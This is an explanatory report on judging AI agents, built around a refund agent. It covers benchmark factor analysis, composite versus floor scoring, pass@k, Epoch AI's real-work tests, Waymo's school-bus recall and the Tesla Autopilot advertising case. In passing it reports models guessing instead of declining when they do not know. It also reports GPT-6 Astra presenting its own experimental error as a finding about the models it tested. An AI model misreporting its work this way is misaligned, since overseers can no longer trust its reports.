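In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting guessed 59 percent of the time when it didn't know an answer, compared with 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Yet Astra knows a great deal and reasons well. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly, and that Astra is also strong on physics reasoning.

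Astra's "hallucination rate" of 59 percent is the share of the questions it didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy. In an invented example, three models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 75 right and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, so 15 of its 90 answers are wrong, or one in six. The second gets 50 right and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest, so 2 of its 52 answers are wrong, or one in 26. The third gets 98 right and the other 2 wrong, which gives it a rate of 100 percent, but it would be the best of the three for most purposes.

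A weak model can also have a low rate because it rarely makes an attempt. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8 percent, close behind the leaders.

Ordinary tests may be part of the cause. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that if a test penalizes wrong answers no more than blanks, companies have a reason to train models to attempt every question. The firm adds that this does little harm in some kinds of work, such as programming, where an attempt may be worth making even if it fails.

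How often a model guesses can also change without much change in what it knows. On an earlier version of the test, whose results aren't comparable with the 59 percent, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51 percent, against 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate.

These questions test memory, but the refund agent will be given the firm's policy, so neither 59 nor 4 percent predicts how it will behave. The firm could find out by writing 50 requests that its policy doesn't settle and counting how many the agent passes to an employee. The firm should also include 50 that the policy does settle, because otherwise an agent that passed on every request would get a perfect score.

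## Whether component abilities rise and fail together

Whether the refund firm can rely on one overall score depends on how independent an AI system's abilities are, and people use the word "independent" in at least three ways:

- unrelated results: across many models, the score for one ability doesn't help to predict the score for the other;
- separate presence: a system can have one ability and lack the other;
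- separate improvement: a change that improves one ability doesn't improve the other.

Two traits can be correlated without always occurring together or changing together. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but some tall people are light, and eating more makes an adult heavier without making her taller. A strong correlation shows only that the results are related, and most of the research on AI models measures correlations.

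### How factor analysis works

The main tool for testing whether abilities rise and fall together is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability, g, explains why people's scores on different mental tests correlate (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Researchers now apply the method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

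Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Then they calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, and look for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that would account for as much of this correlation as possible. With only one factor, a benchmark's "loading" is its correlation with that factor. A loading of 0.9 means the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in that benchmark's scores. Researchers can then look for a second factor in the correlations that the first doesn't account for.

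Principal component analysis, a closely related method, summarizes all the variation in the scores, including variation specific to one benchmark. Its "components" are weighted sums of scores, not abilities that a firm could test separately.

Random numbers also contain chance patterns, so researchers often use a check called parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

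### The evidence for one general ability

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 percent of the variance, every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same in 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance in standardized scores. The second accounted for about 7.6 percent, well below the roughly 13.1 percent that random data could produce.

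Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. But *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure for the WILD dataset, where one factor explained almost 70 percent of the variance, although parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. Krakauer says the first principal component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human tests. By this measure, the abilities tested are more strongly correlated in AI models than in people.

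The research group Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of models. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to a model's rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

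This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 2 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 88 percent.

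Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each model a single capability number to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. That is impressive for a single number per model, although the researchers say that one number can't capture capability cleanly and that they chose it for simplicity.

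### The evidence for several abilities

Predictions from a general factor that explains 75 percent of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark can still be far off for a particular model. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.25, or 10 points, so a model could easily score 10 points lower than its general ability would suggest.

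Some of these gaps follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the whole dataset of benchmark scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second gave positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The second component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering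 and underperforms at math* (2026) supports part of the pattern. It reports that Claude's advantage in programming lasted through most generations, while its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

Zhu tested in two ways whether the 12 benchmarks measure several abilities, and the results conflicted. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and banking procedures, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measure something the other eight don't. In the structural test, these four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

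The predictive test hid one of the four benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their simple average or three factors. The average was off by about 0.474 standard deviations and the three factors by about 0.433. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 20 points, those errors would be about 9.5 and 8.7 points.

The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods built on decision trees, though those methods were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, which suggests that a single average leaves out real information, but not information specific to paid work. The two tests can give different results because a factor counts as separate only if it stands out clearly from random data, which is difficult with 96 configurations, while a prediction test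 can detect a much weaker pattern.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, covering skills from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this general factor, and Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for model size. When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

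He then built a three-layer model in which size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence scores, and measurement error accounts for the rest of the variation in scores. This separates what a system can do from the noise in any one benchmark. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. The third appeared mostly in the largest AI models and mattered most for tasks with many steps.

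Kearns says that including size removed the dominant factor, but his own results don't support that. He had also changed the assumed relation between capability and score from a straight line to an S-curve, and that change alone gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent). When Zhu made a similar change to the leaderboard data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8 percent. Kearns's model predicted hidden tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The number of factors seems to depend heavily on the benchmarks and the method. Of the earlier studies Zhu reviews, one found three factors and another eight.

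It is easier to show that one ability can be present without another, because one clear case is enough. Haznitrama and colleagues had models search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. It could keep track of the search but couldn't reliably do so from an image. A refund agent with the same weakness might correctly apply the damaged-goods policy to a written description of a torn jacket but misjudge a photo of it.

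The same study found almost no correlation (0.09) between models' scores on a set of picture puzzles and their average scores on general benchmarks. The correlation is based on at most ten models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, which is too wide a range to show that the scores are unrelated.

### Why both findings can be true

Scores on different abilities correlate partly because most studies mix old and new models. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on programming and 30 on mathematics, and another scores 30 and 20. Of two models from 2026, one scores 80 on programming and 90 on mathematics, and the other scores 90 and 80. Within each year, the model with the higher programming score has the lower mathematics score, but across all four models the correlation between the two scores is 0.95.

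Epoch AI warns that the range of model release dates affects its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ between tests.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of model age by subtracting the trend over time from every benchmark's scores. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was larger, at 24.1 percentage points. Parallel analysis still supported a single factor after the adjustment, so the age of the models doesn't explain everything. The adjustment also removes some of the real improvements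 that developers made to newer models. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which buyers usually have to do anyway.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as companies specialize. In his data, the first principal component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. Because the later group is so small, this is only weak evidence.

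Benchmarks also leave out many components that matter for deployment, and factor analysis can't find an ability that nobody tested. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks measures whether an agent detects an impostor or admits that a payment failed. Where researchers have tested such abilities, the scores don't always correlate with general skill. In the Princeton reliability study, for example, the most accurate agent tied for last at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

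Finally, a correlation describes how models rank, not whether any of them is good enough. In this invented example, the refund firm has tested four models on two components:

| Model | Applies the refund policy (85% required) | Detects impostors (95% required) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 52% |
| B | 87% | 57% |
| C | 92% | 62% |
| D | 97% | 67% |

The two abilities correlate perfectly, and one factor would explain all of the variance. Three of the models meet the requirement for applying the policy, but none comes close to the requirement for catching impostors. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it starts by subtracting each test's average. Waiting for a better model might not help. If the pattern continued, a model that applied the policy perfectly would still miss 30 percent of impostors.

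The correlation could also be close to zero when the firm has nothing to worry about. If every model scored between 97 and 99 percent on both tests, the differences between their scores would be mostly noise.

### Whether improving one ability improves the others

Spearman thought a general ability caused the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes that claim from the correlations themselves, which can arise in other ways. For example, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small abilities and that different tests share some of them.

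If there were 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test used 80 of them chosen at random, two tests would share about 64 skills and correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. That is close to the average rank correlation of 0.79 between Zhu's benchmarks, even though the example involves no general ability. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities strengthen one another as they develop.

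AI abilities may also rise together for commercial reasons. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on every task, with a "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude's uneven abilities are weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on programming didn't automatically produce exceptional mathematics.

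Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models from the public leaderboard that Kearns used. They estimated a general factor across six benchmarks and a separate factor for the variation it left unexplained on each one. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor but no higher on the one for following instructions. Models that developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher on that factor and 1.03 units lower on the one for "soft reasoning", a more flexible kind of problem-solving. The gain was very consistent across repeated analyses, but the loss was much less so.

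Hardy and colleagues compared different models rather than the same model before and after tuning, so something else about the tuned models could explain the loss. Still, the results suggest that whether two abilities improve separately depends on how the model was changed as well as on the abilities themselves. Making a model larger seems to improve many abilities at once, while training it for one purpose may help with little else and can do some harm. If a vendor tells the refund firm that an update made its agent better at following instructions, the firm shouldn't assume that the agent's judgement in unusual cases improved too.

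### What a buyer can infer from a general score

There is strong evidence that results on the abilities benchmarks usually test are related. The evidence also supports the claim that a system can have one of these abilities and lack another. This matters most in a deployment decision, because a firm deploys one particular system, and a single missing ability can harm the firm. Some kinds of training seem to improve one ability without improving others, but the evidence for this is thinner.

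A general score is therefore a reasonable way to make a shortlist. A model with a much higher score will probably do better on most written tests, including some it hasn't taken. Small differences are less informative. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means the model that does better on one benchmark does worse on the other in about 23 percent of pairs of models. That share is probably higher among models released in the same few months.

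Rankings are especially unstable at the very top. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked models by estimated general ability, only one of the models in the top 1 percent stayed there, although about 90 percent remained in the top tenth.

The firm can't tell from the score whether any component meets the level it requires, and the score is a poor guide to components unlike those in the benchmarks. These studies also compare one model with another, so they don't show whether a single agent makes different kinds of mistakes on the same requests. An agent that misreads 5 percent of requests and misjudges identity in 5 percent could mishandle from 5 to 10 percent of them. To find the actual rate, the firm would have to record both results for each request.

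## How an average score hides a failed component

Suppose the refund firm has now tested its agent on each of the five abilities and found these success rates:

| Component | Success rate |
|---|---|
| understanding the request | 99% |
| checking identity | 97% |
| applying policy | 95% |
| computing the amount | 90% |
| passing on cases outside its remit | 60% |

The mean is (99 + 97 + 95 + 90 + 60) ÷ 5, or 88.2 percent. This is a composite score, one number that combines several results. A vendor could truthfully report it alone, but a buyer would probably conclude that the agent handles about 88 percent of requests correctly, which doesn't follow.

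### From five rates to a whole request

Some requests need all five abilities, as the one about the torn jacket did. Suppose for now that every request does. If failures on different components are independent, so that a mistake about identity makes an arithmetic slip no more or less likely, the share of requests that the agent gets entirely right is the product of the rates:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49

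So an agent that averages 88.2 percent on the parts would get only about 49 percent of whole requests right.

Independence is a convenient assumption and may well be false, since an agent that misreads a request is more likely to pick the wrong rule too. But the firm can work out limits without it. In 100 requests, the agent fails 1, 3, 5, 10 and 40 times on the five components. At worst, no two failures fall on the same request, so they spoil 59 requests and leave 41. At best, the 19 smaller failures all fall on requests that the agent should have passed on and didn't, so only 40 go wrong and 60 succeed. In general,

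1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ success on whole requests ≤ lowest success rate

with zero as the lower limit if the failure rates add up to more than 1. The true figure for this agent is therefore between 41 and 60 percent, however its failures are related. To find it, the firm needs an end-to-end test, which scores the whole task from start to finish.

When every request needs every component, the agent can't complete requests more often than its weakest component succeeds. The mean of the component success rates can't be lower than the lowest rate, so it may overstate how often the agent completes whole requests but never understates it.

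The gap between the average score and the rate of complete success can be much wider when a task has many requirements. An agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 90 percent of the time meets all 20 only 12 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase test has 91 office projects, which models must piece together from thousands of emails, chat threads and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria of any model tested, but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the projects.

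### When the weak component is rarely needed

Most customers don't mention an injured child. Suppose that only 5 percent of requests need passing on, and that those also need the other four abilities because the employee works from what the agent has prepared. Assuming independence again, the agent succeeds on 82.1 percent of ordinary requests (the product of the first four rates) and on 49.3 percent of the others. Overall, that is

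0.95 × 0.821 + 0.05 × 0.493 ≈ 0.805

or 80.5 percent. An agent that passed on every case it should would score 82.1 percent, only 1.6 points more. Yet out of 10,000 requests, 500 need an employee and the agent wrongly keeps 200 of them. The overall score drops by only 164 requests, because the agent would have made some other mistake on the remaining 36 anyway.

A test of ordinary size could easily miss this failure. With 500 requests, a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the firm couldn't reliably distinguish this agent from one with perfect handovers. About 25 of the requests would need an employee, and the agent would fail to hand over about ten of them. Scoring those 25 separately would make the problem obvious.

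The average also gives the vendor a reason to improve other components before handovers. Raising the success rate for computing amounts from 90 to 95 percent would lift the overall score to 84.9 percent, a much bigger gain than from perfect handovers. This would be the right priority if all failures cost the same. But suppose an ordinary failure costs the firm $10 in staff time, and a wrongly kept case costs $500 on average because a few end in court. The 200 kept cases would then cost $100,000 and the roughly 1,790 other failures about $17,900, so 2 percent of requests would cause about 85 percent of the losses.

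### Mean, minimum or floors

The firm has to combine the five results somehow if it wants to choose between agents. It could compare means, compare each agent's lowest result, or set a floor for each component, meaning a minimum result that no strength elsewhere can make up for. With these invented figures, each rule leads to a different choice:

| Component | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Floor |
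|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 99% | 88% | 80% | 75% |
| Checking identity | 97% | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| Applying policy | 95% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Computing the amount | 90% | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| Passing on cases | 60% | 87% | 96% | 95% |
| Mean | 88.2% | 87.8% | 87.4% | |
| Minimum | 60% | 87% | 75% | |

Agent A has the highest mean, B has the highest minimum, and only C meets every floor. The firm set a low floor for understanding because customers will correct a misread request, and a low floor for amounts because its billing program will check them. Nobody else checks identity or notices when the agent has kept a case.

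A mean suits a decision in which strength on one component makes up for weakness on another. It is also useful for tracking progress, because it pools all the data and so is fairly stable. But it depends on how the tester divides the task. If a vendor split "understanding the request" into three tests and agent A scored 99 percent on each, its mean would rise from 88.2 to 91.3 percent with no change in the agent.

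The minimum component score suits a task in which every case needs every component and all failures are about equally bad. It ignores the other scores, so an agent that scores 85 percent on every component ties with one that scores 85 on a single component and 99 on the rest. It is also sensitive to chance. If an agent's true success rate is 90 percent on all five components and the firm tests each on 100 cases, the lowest measured rate will be about 86.5 percent on average. With ten components it would be about 85.4 percent, so the rule penalizes vendors who test more components.

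Floors suit components whose failures differ in seriousness, and they are the best of the three rules for the refund agent. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a hard constraint outside their average. Floors also take the most work to apply, because someone has to justify every number and collect enough cases to test it. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent passes on at least 95 percent of the cases it should pass on, the firm needs 59 such cases without a failure. Finding that many would take about 1,180 ordinary requests, so writing the cases is less work.

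Each added floor also raises the chance of rejecting a good agent by bad luck. If an agent that deserves to pass has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, it has about a 23 percent chance of failing at least one of five. Floors don't guarantee good performance on whole requests either, since an agent that scores exactly 95 percent on all five components could still get as few as 75 percent of requests entirely right. The firm should set a floor for the end-to-end test too, and use the mean only to choose among the agents that remain.

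### Best of ten or ten out of ten

A similar choice arises when an agent attempts the same task several times, between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (k out of k). Both depend on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If each of ten independent attempts has a 60 percent chance of success, the probability that all ten fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the probability of at least one success (pass@10) is 99.99 percent. The probability that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent.

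Pass@10 and pass^10 scores are easier to interpret when converted back to single-attempt success rates. An agent needs to succeed on only 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7 percent, of attempts (about one in 15) to reach a pass@10 of 50 percent, which can be misread as working half the time. To reach a pass^10 of 50 percent, it needs to succeed on 93.3 percent of attempts.

Pass@k is the better measure for a claim about danger because an attacker needs only one success. If a thief gets past the refund agent's identity check in 3 percent of attempts, 20 attempts give him about a 46 percent chance of getting through. If the login page locks the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 9 percent. A tester should set k to the number of attempts that the system allows and an attacker has the resources to make. A few failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, since even after ten failures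 in a row, the success rate could be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

To judge a claim that the agent is dependable, the firm should ask for pass^k. A customer gets one refund, and it doesn't help her that the agent would have got it right on another try. Pass^k is demanding, though. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time has a pass^10 of 90 percent and a pass^100 of only 37 percent, so k should match something real, such as the number of refunds in a batch that nobody reviews.

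A high pass@k figure can be useful to a programmer who can run ten attempts against a good set of tests and keep one that works. It is much less useful when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

These formulas also assume that p is the same for every task. If an agent always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, pass@10 and pass^10 are both 60 percent. Most agents fall between these two cases, so a vendor should measure pass@10 and pass^10 by running repeated attempts instead of calculating them from an average.

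### Similar index scores, different work

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how little an overall score can reveal about a particular job. The group gave models tasks that its employees do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to measure broad capability rather than specific skills.

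An employer using only the index score would have chosen almost at random between the model that averaged 65 percent and the one that averaged 82 percent.

An earlier pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also had similar overall scores. Both averaged 65 percent in the October round of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164. But when Lee scored the models on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics.

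The 17-point gap may be partly due to chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design and research planning, and that each model got one attempt per task. If the November round was about as small, a couple of unlucky attempts could have moved an average by several points.

Epoch's percentages are averages too. A score of 65 percent in October meant that a model's work met 65 percent of the items on the grading rubric, and Hong and her co-authors stress that this is still a failed task. They would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those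 models. A reader can't tell from "65 percent" that the model could run an experiment but missed its own mistake in the results.

The average also leaves out work that AI already does well enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping it makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means the score doesn't estimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

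### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a very good overall crash record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own calculation, they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to flaws in the comparison.

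During the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, one stopped for a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which noted that the cars were driving about two million miles a week and that there had probably been other cases. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

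Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because of a narrow fault, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The Cruise collision also involved a car that stopped and then wrongly moved again.

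Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. A crash record counts only crashes, so these violations couldn't have affected it, whereas the refund agent's average fell by 1.6 points. Even a fault that caused crashes would have taken time to show, because the record accumulates over years and the cars had already driven more than 100 million miles before the August release.

The violations weren't especially rare per mile. There were 12 citations in the seven weeks from late September to mid-November. At two million miles a week, that is about one every 1.2 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo's cars are in a crash with an injury, which is about once every 1.5 million. A better measure would be how often a car fails when it meets a stopped school bus, but the recall report doesn't give that figure.

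When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. The comparison helps a city judge whether it is better off with these cars, and a city that banned them over school buses might end up with more injured pedestrians. Austin's school district had the narrower question of whether the cars would remain stopped while children crossed. It asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off students. Waymo refused, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

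The company finished installing the fix by November 17, 2025, but the violations continued, and at least one involved a different component. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, doesn't yet name a cause. A test of the software alone might have counted this as a success because the software stopped the car and asked for help, even though the system as a whole failed. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so an average driver is not a very demanding standard for this component.

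In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the fix was adequate. It says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public and that the review isn't a finding against the company. The majority is also weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards included most of a school year. Even if the monthly rate had fallen by 70 percent, nine months at the new rate would produce more incidents than two at the old one. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting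 a ticket.

Waymo has issued other recalls in 2026 for faults that appear only in particular conditions. According to NHTSA, it issued one because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and another because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Before it had a permanent fix for either fault, Waymo tightened its weather limits for the first and restricted freeway driving for the second.

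## How regulators read capability labels in advertising

An advertisement can hide a weak component as easily as an average can. When US regulators suspect this, they ask what a reasonable buyer would take the words to mean and whether the seller had evidence for that meaning. They don't need to decide whether the product deserves its label.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, set out the first test in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something that would affect their choice, even if the seller did not intend to mislead them. If reasonable buyers could understand the words in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. An advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable buyers.

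Under the second test, the FTC expects a seller to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before publishing it, and it expects more evidence when a false claim would do more harm. A seller who guessed correctly has still broken this rule.

Before applying either test to "autonomous", a regulator has to write out what buyers would infer from the word. A retailer might reasonably infer that an "autonomous refund agent" decides on refunds without approval, checks the requester's identity, and escalates cases it can't handle. Evidence can support or contradict each of these claims. The vendor's 96 percent score on requests from honest customers might be a reasonable basis for the claim that the agent decides on refunds without approval, but it doesn't support the claim that the agent checks identity.

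However, the tests cover only what buyers take the label to mean. If every retailer assumed that its own login page checked identity, the vendor would have deceived nobody by leaving out identity checks, but thieves would still get through.

### The accusations against Tesla

California's case against Tesla shows regulators splitting a label in this way. Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 for driver-assistance features. Both are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road. In May 2018, two advocacy groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate how Tesla was marketing Autopilot.

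The DMV licenses companies to make and sell cars in California. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of false advertising. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the filing against Tesla's dealer licence, lists four examples, mainly from the company's website:

- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- a statement that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat";
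- a description of a journey in which the car takes the destination from the owner's calendar, drives there through city streets and freeways, drops her at the entrance and parks itself.

The last two claims are much easier to check than the names. "No action required" is false if the driver has to supervise, and an engineer could test the functions that make up the journey one by one. The names don't state anything explicitly, so the DMV had to argue that they implied the cars would operate as autonomous vehicles. The cars couldn't do that when the advertisements ran or when the DMV filed its case.

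The DMV's charges roughly match the two tests. It alleged that the statements were untrue or misleading, and that they were "not based on facts".

In June 2022, Tesla's disclaimer said that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the labels and so did "not cure the violation". The FTC took a similar position in its 1983 statement, which says that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline because a reasonable reader may read only the headline.

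### Tesla's defence

Tesla's lawyer argued at the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla also explains this in the owner's manual. The name "Autopilot" had a reasonable analogy behind it too, since an aircraft's autopilot does much of the flying while a pilot remains responsible.

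Another of Tesla's defences was that the name was aspirational. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports the company's argument that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Tesla also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the name as a literal description of what the car will eventually do.

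Tesla also objected that the DMV had known about both names for years without acting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The objection about delay has some merit as a matter of fairness, but a buyer in 2021 couldn't have learned from the DMV's inaction what her car would do.

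Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, heard the case over five days in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* describes her reasoning in detail. She found that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She found "Autopilot" ambiguous, but a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot didn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention. A label can therefore be defensible by analogy and still mislead. Cox also rejected the claim that "no action required" described a future system, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

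She also considered surveys of how people understood the marketing, including one Tesla had commissioned. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* says that survey found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is very critical of Tesla, so its reading of the survey deserves some caution. If the figure is right, most buyers understood the names, but the confused third would still be a significant minority under the FTC's test.

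### A penalty that never took effect

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. She rejected financial restitution because the case hadn't established a quantifiable loss.

The DMV adopted the administrative law judge's findings on December 16, 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, meaning the suspension won't be enforced, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" by then.

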